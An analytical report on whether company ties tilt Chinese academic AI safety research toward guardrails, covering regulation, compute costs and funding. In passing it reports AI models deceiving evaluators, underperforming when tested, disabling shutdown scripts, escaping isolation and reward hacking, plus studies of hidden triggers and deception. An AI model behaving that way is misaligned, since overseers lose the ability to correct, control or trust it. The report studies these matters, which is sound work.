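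In 2025 Yang was also an anchor author on a paper about a method that rewards a model for monitoring its own reasoning for deception. The method reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8 percent in the researchers' tests, according to Concordia AI. The other anchor author was at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

Topics can also vary widely between papers from the same institutions when no company is involved. In April 2025, researchers from Fudan and the Shanghai Innovation Institute posted OpenDeception, a benchmark for deceptive behaviour. About five weeks later, researchers from the same two institutions posted ReasoningShield, which is about content safety. Because topics vary this much anyway, a comparison of industry-linked and unlinked papers by the same group would need many pairs to show whether the ties have an effect.

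Companies also vary their topics. WeChat worked with Peking University on hidden triggers in AI agents, which is a security topic, and with Renmin on oversight. Knowing that a group works with WeChat therefore doesn't help much in predicting what they will study together.

### Ties that author lists miss

The two interns on the Xiaohongshu paper list only academic affiliations. If no company employee had co-authored it, the note on the first page would be the only sign of the company's role.

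Acknowledgements can also leave out industry ties. Yang and colleagues name only public funders, the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the Beijing Nova Program. A search for company funding would miss their tie to Tencent, which appears in the author list. The papers by Deng and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues are among those that give no funding information before their reference lists. The author lists of the first two show a company affiliation. The paper by Ji and colleagues shows no sign of company money, but without a funding statement, readers can't rule it out.

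A single author list also can't show whether an industry tie later leads to a job. S-Eval lists one author at Zhejiang University, and the OpenClaw paper, published two years later, lists the same name at Ant Group. If this is the same person, a researcher on a joint project with Alibaba later went to work for Ant, its affiliate.

Companies also support academic safety research by releasing models, which sorting papers by their authors doesn't capture. Ji and colleagues ran their experiments on models that Meta, Google and Alibaba had released for anyone to download. Pan and colleagues mainly chose such models because a system built on OpenAI's models could copy only its own software, and the copy would still depend on OpenAI's servers. In both cases, academics with no visible company tie could do long-term research because companies had published their models. If Chinese companies stopped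 releasing models, groups without a company partner would find this work much harder.

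## Regulation and what it leads companies to ask for

Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public, it has to satisfy regulators that the chatbot won't produce forbidden content. Any tilt toward near-term work might therefore come from the state's demand for guardrails, which companies and academics both supply, rather than from industry ties. If that demand fully explains the tilt, professors would study much the same topics without their company partners.

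### What the rules require

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 4 forbids content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and requires companies to prevent discrimination and respect privacy. Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm. If a company finds that its model has produced illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model and report the matter.

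Kristy Loke writes in the notes by Graylin and colleagues that the State Council told regulators to keep their prohibitions narrow and avoid deterring good-faith innovation.

Article 2 exempts universities, companies and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A professor therefore has no legal duty to work on content safety. The rules can affect academic research only indirectly, for example through company partners, state grants or students' job prospects.

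The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, titled *Cybersecurity Technology*. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. It grew out of a February 2024 document by TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, which closely follow the five points of Article 4.

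| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting violence or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | Gross factual errors, answers that don't help the user |

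None of the 31 risks is about a model that deceives its testers, resists correction or escapes human control.

The standard also sets pass marks. For the main test, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. Testers put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model and read the answers themselves. They also use software to judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In both checks, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every listed risk.

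A model could do well on this test by refusing to answer almost anything, so another test measures refusals. It uses one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each. If they draw exactly 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. The questions it should answer have to include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

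Similar limits apply to training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Testers read at least 4,000 items of the finished training data, and 96 percent must be acceptable.

These numbers are less strict than they look. The "T" in the standard's name means it is recommended, not compulsory, and most of the test methods are in an appendix "for reference". A company that writes its own questions can also influence how hard they are. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. Still, a company seeking approval for a chatbot has good reason to meet the standard, because it supports the registration process.

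### From pass marks to research topics

Several of the requirements create technical problems that an academic could write a paper about.

| Requirement | Research that would help | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Question banks, updated at least monthly | Software that writes new test questions | Guardrails |
| Automated checks of answers | Models that judge whether an answer is harmful | Guardrails |
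| At least 95 percent refusals on one set of questions and at most 5 percent on the other | Training that separates harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them | Guardrails |
| Monitoring of users' inputs for attacks | Jailbreak detection | Guardrails |
| Regular checks for hidden triggers in the model | Methods for finding and removing them | Neither |

S-Eval, the test that Zhejiang University and Alibaba built, provides the first two. Companies can also use the refusal limits as ready-made numerical targets for one-year contracts.

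The 90 percent mark applies to what the model itself produces, before any other software processes it, so a company can't pass with a filter alone. Companies need safer models as well as better filters, which makes alignment training useful too. Interpretability can also help, as with the filter from Xi'an Jiaotong University. But a method for supervising systems more capable than people doesn't help a company meet the standard, and neither does proof that its model has no hidden goals.

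Companies and universities helped the state write these requirements. The standard lists 41 drafting organisations. Judging by their names, 23 are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Ant, Baidu and DeepSeek, and eight are universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Zhejiang. The rest are state agencies and research institutes. Apparent state demand may therefore partly reflect what companies thought they could meet and what professors already knew how to test.

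Someone can help write content rules and also study loss of control. The rules' individual drafters include a Pan Xudong, apparently the Fudan researcher who led the studies of AI systems that copy themselves.

### What the standards bodies plan next

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group devoted to AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs come from bodies such as the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks in advance. But the priorities that TC260 published a few days later, which Concordia AI lists, are mostly closer to current products:

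- grading AI applications by security risk
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- chatbots that imitate people
- agent safety
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

If these priorities lead to standards with pass marks, companies will probably want more help with guardrails and agents. Agent safety overlaps with both guardrails and long-term work. A standard requiring that people be able to interrupt an agent would create demand for a modest version of loss-of-control research, but a standard on vetting add-ons would not.

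The push on agents also had an immediate cause. On 5 February 2026 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in OpenClaw, the agent that Tsinghua and Ant later analysed. The national emergency team and the Ministry of State Security issued guidance in March, and TC260 drafted instructions for installing, using and removing the software safely. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed commitments on agent safety in early February. A company looking for academic help with OpenClaw that spring could have been responding to the state, to its customers or to the security flaws themselves.

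State-backed benchmarks show how quickly official priorities can change. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 that covered topics such as "appeal for power". According to ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, CAICT's published results for the first quarter of 2025 dealt only with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Later that year CAICT also published results on the security of coding models. In February 2026 it released a second version of the benchmark, with a category for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and dangerous misuse.

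CAICT has been slower to test for those risks than to list them. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and the first results were for agents that run on personal devices. Companies take part through an industry alliance, and ChinAI notes that most published results are anonymous. Doing badly therefore does little harm to a company's reputation, so the benchmark probably creates less demand for research than a registration requirement does.

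Another state-led benchmark began in July 2026. The risks it covers include data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). So some practical testing still focused on everyday failures, even in a year when officials spoke more about loss of control.

### How companies respond

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that political content is the most pressing constraint on Chinese developers. Lee says they worry more about breaking content rules, which could endanger their business, than about the dangers of future models. A chatbot's answer about a political leader could cause trouble immediately, which makes it hard to prioritise a catastrophe that may be ten years away.

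Lee sees the main tension in China as between control and speed. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator want control over information. The state's economic planners and the industry ministry want rapid adoption, with a target of more than 90 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Agents and chatbots that behave predictably now are useful for both goals, which don't require much research on superhuman systems.

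The passage on developers' worries cites no interviews or company documents, so it is an informed judgement rather than a finding. Graylin's conversations in Shanghai support it. He reports that developers treat safety as compliance and already find the rules burdensome. His contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information, and he found little attention even to the misuse of AI for chemical or biological weapons. But people with connections to regulators may be especially likely to see safety that way, and Graylin doesn't say how many he spoke to.

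Company disclosures seem consistent with this picture at first. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of the 31 had results available by launch. Another 13 models had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and the remaining 813 had no safety disclosure at all.

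In this count, a company that tested all its models against the national standard but showed the results only to regulators would look the same as one that ran no tests. The count also doesn't show whether the unpublished tests were about content or loss of control. It gives a minor variant of a model the same weight as a flagship, and it begins two years before the Interim Measures. It does show that companies seldom tell the public about safety testing, so academic papers such as S-Eval may be among the few places where outsiders can see how Chinese models perform.

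### Companies that go beyond compliance

In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness to keep models in line with human intentions and safety constraints as they become more capable and autonomous. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report that no other leading Chinese AI laboratory had such a department. The new department sounds much closer to Western alignment research than the data and safety department that ByteDance reportedly created in August.

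The Paper, a Shanghai news site, first reported the new department after obtaining an internal email, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that ByteDance then began recruiting ten researchers worldwide and promised long-term investment in safety. Ten is few for a company of ByteDance's size, and the department has had little time to publish or choose academic partners. The topics of any joint projects with academics will help test the claim that industry ties push academic research toward near-term guardrails.

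The evidence from DeepSeek is older but weaker. Lee cites a South China Morning Post report, based on an unnamed source, that DeepSeek tests its own models for frontier risks without publishing the results. In October 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Reducing reward hacking makes agents more useful, so DeepSeek would have a commercial reason to work on it even if nobody worried about losing control of AI.

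Some company leaders also talk openly about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". These statements show ambition more than caution, but a company that really expects its models to train themselves will eventually need ways to supervise that training, whatever the content rules require.

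The content rules can't explain these activities, because the national standard doesn't call for them, but the companies may still be responding to the state. ByteDance announced its department a month after an official framework gave new prominence to loss of control, and any large Chinese company has reason to act early on signals from regulators. DeepSeek's position is even harder to interpret, since Graylin describes the company as partly state-owned.

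### Do academics without company partners follow the rules too?

If the state's demand reaches academics directly, groups without company ties should lean toward guardrails about as much as groups with such ties. The evidence so far is mixed.

The May 2024 special issue supports this prediction, because the lead authors of its ten ordinary articles did not work for companies, yet none of the articles covered oversight or loss of control. But some co-authors may have worked for companies.

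In Concordia's newsletters, by contrast, as many of the papers with no company named were about long-term safety as about guardrails. Regulation hadn't pushed all those academics toward guardrails, though the newsletters would miss many who had moved to routine content safety.

One of those papers, the Beijing Foreign Studies University study of "core socialist values", shows how the state's priorities can influence research at a university with no visible company partner. Its subject is the heading of the first group of risks in the national standard, and researchers in a country without such rules would be very unlikely to choose it.

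Most guardrail topics are less distinctive. Researchers worldwide study jailbreaks, and many in China would do so even without the Interim Measures. A rise in Chinese jailbreak papers after 2023 would therefore be weak evidence of regulation's influence, because ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals became popular at about the same time. Work on political content is a better indicator, as are Chinese-language tests of whether a model refuses acceptable questions about China's history and government.

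A researcher could count the Chinese safety papers that cite GB/T 45654, its drafts or the 2024 document that preceded it, or that reuse its 31 risks. If papers with and without company authors did this equally often, the rules would seem to influence academics without help from companies. If nearly all the papers that did this had company authors, the rules would more likely be reaching academics through companies. Academics can respond to a rule without citing it, so the count would be a minimum.

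### Did research topics move with official texts?

The second test uses timing. If state demand determines what academics study, work on loss of control should increase after officials take up the subject.

Officials took up AI safety gradually. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum called for a system to supervise it. An interviewee of the China Media Project noted that the document placed AI safety under public safety, not content. TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, already mentioned that AI might one day copy itself and try to take control from people. Xi Jinping spoke publicly of AI loss of control at the World AI Conference in July 2026, apparently for the first time, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. It also includes doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as researchers abroad understand it.

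Version 3.0 of the framework goes much further. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the internet regulator and released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released", 2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It refers to reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, and of others that deliberately did worse when they detected a test. It also lists poor interpretability as a risk and says that AI may improve itself at a speed and in a direction that people cannot predict or control.

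That covers most long-term safety work. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further and warned that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs points out that some readers may take this as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

Long-term research in China began before most of these texts. Concordia was listing Chinese work on interpretability and scalable oversight by spring 2024, so academics didn't need official attention to start on these topics, although it may have encouraged more of them to do so later. Fudan's first paper on self-copying systems came out three months after the 2024 framework mentioned that danger. That is a short time to plan and finish such a study, and the researchers may well have begun before the framework appeared.

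The changes in CAICT's benchmark allow a rough check of the regulatory explanation. During 2025 the published results stopped covering power-seeking and concentrated on hallucinations and coding models. If Chinese academics had followed CAICT closely, work on deception should have slowed soon afterwards. Instead, OpenDeception, DeceptionBench, *Evaluation Faking* and the Tsinghua simulations of models that concealed harmful actions all appeared in 2025. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, but only weakly, because few academics have to care what CAICT measures and some of the work probably began in 2024.

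It is too early to know whether Framework 3.0 has changed research. No published count of Chinese safety papers covers the months since September, and many papers from those months will report projects that began before the framework appeared. A useful count would run well into 2027. It would also need to compare Chinese papers with those from other countries, because interest in loss of control rose worldwide in 2026. The framework mentions models that escaped isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. This probably refers to the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face that July. Such an incident could influence officials and researchers independently.

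Researchers also influence officials. The framework's description of models that deceive their testers draws on findings that safety researchers had already published. The head of TC260's working group runs a laboratory that studies interpretability. If papers on long-term safety increase after an official text is released, part of the reason may be that its drafters knew what their colleagues were working on.

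### When a company passes on the state's demand

Regulation and industry ties can both explain the same research. The state may require a chatbot to refuse 95 percent of a set of questions, and the company that runs it may then pay a professor to find out how. In that case the rule created the demand, but the professor wouldn't have taken up the problem without the tie.

The invented figures below show why these cases are hard to tell apart. Each is the percentage of safety papers that are about guardrails.

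| What is really happening (invented data) | Linked papers, with rules | Unlinked papers, with rules | Linked papers, without rules | Unlinked papers, without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules influence all academics directly | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Companies pass on the state's demand | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Companies want guardrails anyway | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Researchers can observe only the first two columns of figures in China today. They could use these to identify the first situation, because linked and unlinked papers would look the same. They couldn't tell the other two situations apart, because those differ only in what companies would ask for if the rules didn't exist.

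New rules could redirect companies' academic partners as well as the companies themselves, if companies are only passing on the state's demand for guardrails. If companies want guardrails for their own reasons, changing the rules would do little, and independent funding would be a more promising way to change the balance of research.

Tencent's lists of research topics hint that companies pass the state's demand on to academics. In 2025 Tencent requested ways to make AI-generated content comply with the rules, which comes close to handing academics a legal duty. Its 2023 security topics did not include the safety of AI models. But Tencent was also selling more AI products by 2025, and it had needed to detect harmful posts on its social networks long before the Interim Measures.

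Companies don't pass on to academics everything the state wants. Work on lists of forbidden political terms is sensitive, so a company may prefer to keep it in-house and ask academics for help with general jailbreak defence. Companies also ask for work the rules don't require. For example, nothing in the national standard corresponded to the oversight papers that academics wrote with Xiaohongshu and Tencent.

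Some comparisons could substitute for the missing columns. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that sells models only to other businesses or only abroad should face less pressure from them. If its joint papers with Chinese academics focused on guardrails as much as Tencent's or Alibaba's, the Chinese rules would probably not be the main reason. Such a company could have other reasons to focus on guardrails, though, because business customers may also insist on strong protection against jailbreaks and foreign markets have their own rules.

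A change in the rules would be more informative. Suppose TC260 turned part of Framework 3.0 into a standard with pass marks, and companies registering a chatbot had to show that the model didn't behave differently during tests. If companies had only been passing on the state's demands, their academic partners should soon publish more on deception, while groups without company ties should change less. Industry ties would then be steering academics toward long-term safety work.

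## Computing power and research money

University groups may study guardrails because that is the safety research they can afford. A professor with four GPUs and a one-year grant can test jailbreaks on finished models but can't train a large model under several kinds of supervision. If cost is the main obstacle to long-term safety work such as research on oversight, the professor would choose the same topics without a company partner.

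### What three typical projects cost

The estimates below use assumed round prices, not quotes from sellers. They assume that a data-centre GPU costs $2 an hour and completes 150 trillion operations a second in practice. They also assume that paid access to a model costs $1 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that it reads and $5 per million that it writes. The estimates double the total to cover pilots and failed runs, and they exclude wages.

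| | Jailbreak benchmark | Interpretability study | Oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 21, through paid access | One open-weight model with 8 billion parameters | One open-weight model with 70 billion parameters |
| One run | 22,000 requests per model, with 500 tokens in each request and each answer | Record activations over 500 million tokens and break them into readable parts | Train on 1 billion tokens of the model's own answers, scored by a supervisor |
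| Cost of one run | $1,960 | 20 GPU-hours, or $40 | 3,100 GPU-hours, or $6,200 |
| Number of runs | 1 | 20, for different layers and settings | 15, for five kinds of supervision tried three times each |
| Total after doubling | About $4,000 | About $1,600 | About $190,000 |

The benchmark is the same size as the main test in S-Eval, a project by Zhejiang University and Alibaba. It produces 462,000 answers, using about 231 million input tokens, which cost $231, and about 231 million output tokens, which cost $1,155. A second model then judges every answer, using about 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens each time, for another $580.

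The interpretability study uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's activations into parts that are easier to understand. A model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, so running 500 million tokens through the 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 billion billion operations, or about 15 hours on one GPU. Training the autoencoder adds perhaps five hours. A lab with four suitable GPUs could finish all the runs, including the failures, in a little over eight days.

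Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one run of the oversight experiment needs about 780 GPU-hours for training alone. The model also generates the answers it learns from, and other models help judge them. The estimate assumes these steps quadruple the total.

The main comparison would hold even if GPU prices were twice as high, because the oversight experiment needs more than a hundred times as many GPU-hours as the interpretability study. One of Tencent's 2023 Rhino-Bird grants would pay for either of the cheaper projects several times over, but the oversight experiment would cost as much as seven to nine of those grants.

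Memory is a harder limit than money. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or roughly 1,100 gigabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model, while four 80-gigabyte GPUs have a total of 320 gigabytes. A lab can train only a small add-on to the model instead, but the results may not show what full training would do.

Much oversight research doesn't need that much computing. The first experiment in the Xiaohongshu study of critiques needed no AI model. Tests for deception can be cheap too. If each of the 14,400 simulations in *Nuclear Deployed*, the Tsinghua study of models in high-stakes situations, had produced 20,000 tokens, generating the text would have cost about $1,400 at the assumed price. A shortage of computing is therefore a poor reason for a lab to study jailbreaks rather than deception, unless it wants to study how deception develops during training.

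### What academic groups have

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. The survey is apparently the one in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which asked academics in April 2024 what they could use for a single project. Between 70 and 80 percent used GPUs to run models, train them further or train small ones, and 57 percent used them to analyse models, which is close to interpretability. Seventeen percent trained models of under a billion parameters from scratch.

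The researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. They probably reached few people at universities in mainland China, where Twitter is blocked.

Shortages of computing power stop some research. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 57 percent of the language-technology researchers who responded had been unable to run experiments for lack of computing power, while 36 percent reported no shortage. The survey combined academics and company employees. Researchers at small companies reported the fewest problems although they had some of the fewest GPUs, so whether researchers run short evidently depends on what they try to do as well as on the equipment they have.

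The data on Chinese researchers come from papers, not questionnaires. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,360 that gave both the type and number of GPUs, they multiplied the number by each chip's theoretical speed. The median for 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations a second, the theoretical speed of four Nvidia A100 chips.

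About 30 percent of papers involving China were in the top fifth for their year by this measure, a higher share than for any other country or region in the comparison. Chinese researchers therefore don't appear to have unusually few chips. But these papers include some with company authors, and Chen and colleagues found that papers with company involvement tended to use much more computing power. Papers from universities alone might rank lower. The data also don't include projects that researchers abandoned for lack of chips.

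American academics face a similar shortage. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. Large training experiments should therefore be rare at universities in both countries. Because universities in both countries share this shortage, only the additional shortage caused by American export controls could explain why Chinese academics would choose different topics from American ones.

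### Chip limits and safety testing

The claim that chip limits weaken Chinese safety work comes mainly from companies. Several people told Graylin in Shanghai that American restrictions leave Chinese labs with less computing power for testing and evaluation, and that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. Practitioners also said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Engineers have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips, which may slow a lab down and leave it with fewer staff for other work.

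The people making this argument had something to gain from it, since the request Graylin heard most often was for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists. He gives no figures for how much testing any lab has dropped. A large jailbreak benchmark costs about $4,000, so export controls would not make a leading developer skip it. The argument is more plausible for tests in which agents work for hours or days, or for repeated tests during training.

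Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't directly imply the tilt in academic research that critics of industry ties describe. Testing a finished chatbot is near-term guardrail work, so companies with too few chips would do less of it. Universities would do more only if companies passed the work on to them. A company might well do that with tests that need little computing power, but then it would be choosing the academics' topic, and the chip shortage would be affecting their research through an industry tie.

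The shortage may ease. Triolo expected Chinese developers to have more domestic computing power by the end of 2026, and more access to advanced Nvidia chips outside China. If universities get some of this capacity, large training experiments should become more common in their papers from 2027, including papers with no company author. If universities get it but their research topics stay the same, the shortage was probably not the main limit on what they studied.

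### Why interpretability is a bad fit for this explanation

Many small Chinese models are free to download, so a university group can study their internals without an industry partner. The Cognitive Revolution cites two interpretability papers from March 2026. One concerns the gap between a model's apparent compliance and what its internal activations show, and the other is about finding the circuits responsible for safe behaviour. Most academics already have the equipment for this kind of work.

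*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It compared the computing power used in papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses) across several fields, with security and explainable AI as separate categories. The median for security papers was somewhat lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The only clear difference was that papers about pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

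The comparison between fields is weak evidence because 86 percent of the papers were about language in general, leaving few in the two categories that matter here. Reported GPU counts are also often too low. Of the 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could check with the first author, 46 percent had used more GPUs than reported.

Interpretability research becomes expensive when the model is very large. Some leading Chinese open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, about three times the combined memory of four 80-gigabyte GPUs. A group may therefore be able to explain how a small model refuses a request but be unable to check the finding on the model that millions of people use.

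Even with a large cluster, a research group would still lack the copies of models that companies save during training and seldom publish. Triolo notes that evaluating the most advanced models also takes access to the systems used to train them.

A lack of computing power is a good explanation for why Chinese academics don't run large training experiments or study the largest models. If a count found that they also neglected interpretability research on small models, that lack would be a poor explanation, and the cause would have to be something else, such as company influence or a lack of grants or trained supervisors.

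### State grants and company contracts

Going by official statistics from recent years, companies pay for very roughly a quarter to a third of university research in China, compared with about 6 percent in the United States. These figures cover all subjects, and the share for AI safety could be quite different.

Chinese universities call state-funded projects "vertical" and projects funded by companies and other outside clients "horizontal." Horizontal projects are so common that a company contract is weaker evidence of an unusual relationship in China than in the United States. That also makes it harder to find suitable comparison groups, because a professor with no company money may be unusual in other ways.

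State money is available for at least some long-term topics. The National Natural Science Foundation's programme for explainable AI could cover interpretability. The science ministry's main AI programme grew out of a 2017 national plan whose goals already included safe, reliable and controllable AI. That wording is broad enough to cover content filters or studies of loss of control. There seems to be no public breakdown of state grants by safety topic, so the balance between near-term and long-term work is unknown.

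If grants limit academics, interpretability should do better than scalable oversight or deception, because explainable AI has been a recognised field for longer and has its own programme. But the newer topics still get some state money without that recognition. For example, the Renmin and Tencent study of strong models that mislead weak supervisors had state funding.

State and company money also often support the same paper. Worldwide, among the foundation-model papers whose funders Hao and colleagues could classify, about 85 percent listed government funding, 29 percent corporate funding and 10 percent foundation funding. These shares overlap, so at least 14 percent of these papers, or about half of those with corporate funding, also had government funding. Only about 15 percent of all the papers listed the country and agency behind their funding, so the sample may be unrepresentative,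 and the figures aren't specific to China.

This overlap makes it hard to tell which funder influenced a topic. A state grant may pay for a student's basic work on language models, and a company contract may then pay for applying that work to jailbreaks. The overlap also means that company money need not replace public money, as long as the group has enough students for both kinds of project.

### Why little charitable money reaches safety researchers

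Private donors helped build the American safety nonprofits that have no real counterpart in China. The Cognitive Revolution describes the typical path as a few people persuading one wealthy patron to fund them, then pursuing an unpopular idea for a decade. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the American funder Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. That is about 900 times the size of one of Ant's 2026 academic grants.

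Nick Corvino argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". According to EconoTimes, he blames limited philanthropy and a lack of full-time jobs, and thinks China's funding system and its rules for nonprofits favour work inside established institutions. Companies that sell safety services depend on paying customers, who would probably rather buy tests and filters for their current products than research on superhuman AI, so researchers who left universities would still face commercial demand.

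There are no good figures to test Corvino's view of the sums involved. EconoTimes cites a report called *Giving China 2024*, which estimates that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023. Scientific research got 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion), or nearly 10 percent of the total, but the report gives no figure for AI safety.

More domestic charity might not make researchers independent of business. According to the same report, companies gave 77 percent of the donations and individuals 22 percent. A corporate donation may leave a professor freer than a contract with a list of deliverables, but a large gift from Tencent or Alibaba would still be an industry tie.

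China's Overseas NGO Law, in force since 2017, is an obstacle for foreign donors. It requires a foreign nonprofit that wants to work in mainland China to either register an office there or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary activity must pass through the partner's bank account, with separate accounts for the project. A nonprofit that does neither can't run activities in the mainland or pay someone else to run them on its behalf.

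Suppose an American foundation wants to give $200,000 to two researchers in Beijing who have left their university to study oversight. It can't send them the money directly, but it could look for a Chinese institution willing to act as its partner, file the project and pay the money into that institution's account. The obvious partner is a university, which may want one of its own professors in charge. The researchers could get their funding, but they would lose much of their independence.

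The law doesn't cut Chinese academics off from foreign research, because it leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities to other regulations and applies to nonprofits, not companies. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, for example, can work with a Chinese professor without using either route. Foreign companies can therefore work with Chinese academics more easily than foreign nonprofits can, which probably makes industry ties more common.

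A lack of philanthropy affects groups with and without company ties, so it can't easily explain a difference between their topics. It better explains a shortage of long-term work overall, especially work too unusual to help an academic career. But Chinese academics can use ideas that Western donors have already paid to develop. Slides at the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub carried the logos of Redwood Research and other Western safety organisations, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The speakers also hoped to send students abroad and host visiting researchers, which would provide some of what independent organisations offer without requiring anyone to leave the university.

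### When a shortage creates the tie

A research group short of chips or grants has a good reason to look for a company partner. The same shortage can also determine the group's choice of topic, which makes the company look responsible for a choice it didn't influence.

Suppose that 50 of 100 university groups are short of chips and 50 have enough, and that all of them publish equally often. Thirty of the groups short of chips have company partners, as do 10 of the others. With or without a partner, the groups short of chips write 70 percent of their papers on guardrails, and the others write 40 percent. Guardrails then make up 62.5 percent of the papers from groups with partners and 50 percent of the rest. This gap of 12.5 percentage points arises without any company influence, because the groups short of chips are more likely both to have partners and to write about guardrails.

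The example assumes that groups stay short of chips after they find a partner. If the companies supplied enough chips and set no conditions, the 30 poorer groups with partners might behave like the better-equipped ones. Guardrails would then make up 40 percent of the papers from groups with partners and 50 percent of those from groups without partners, so industry ties would be moving research toward long-term topics.

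Public subsidies may make a company partner more valuable. Several Chinese cities give out vouchers that pay part of the cost of computing. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes them as subsidies for firms. Shenzhen's first vouchers, in March 2025, were worth nearly 200 million yuan and went to about 40 firms. The average award was close to 5 million yuan, or about $700,000, which is more than three times the cost of the oversight experiment. Hangzhou sets aside 250 million yuan a year. If universities can't apply for these vouchers themselves, a research group may be able to benefit from them only through a company.

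Sun argues that the chip shortage gives the state influence over companies without direct orders. Export controls make foreign chips scarce, so companies turn to subsidised Chinese computing, which gives them more reason to follow the state's priorities. In one Beijing development zone, the subsidy covers 40 percent of the cost of computing on Chinese chips and 30 percent on other chips.

A company could similarly influence a professor who needs its chips by offering them only for certain topics. But Sun describes what the subsidies reward and doesn't measure whether firms changed their behaviour in response, so the argument is only a plausible model of how academics might be influenced.

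Professors may also need companies' chips less than this suggests. Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much GPU capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking among papers on the same topic from the same year. Most highly cited papers were outside the top fifth for computing power. Academics who mainly want to be cited can do well with modest equipment, though the finding doesn't help those whose research requires training a large model.

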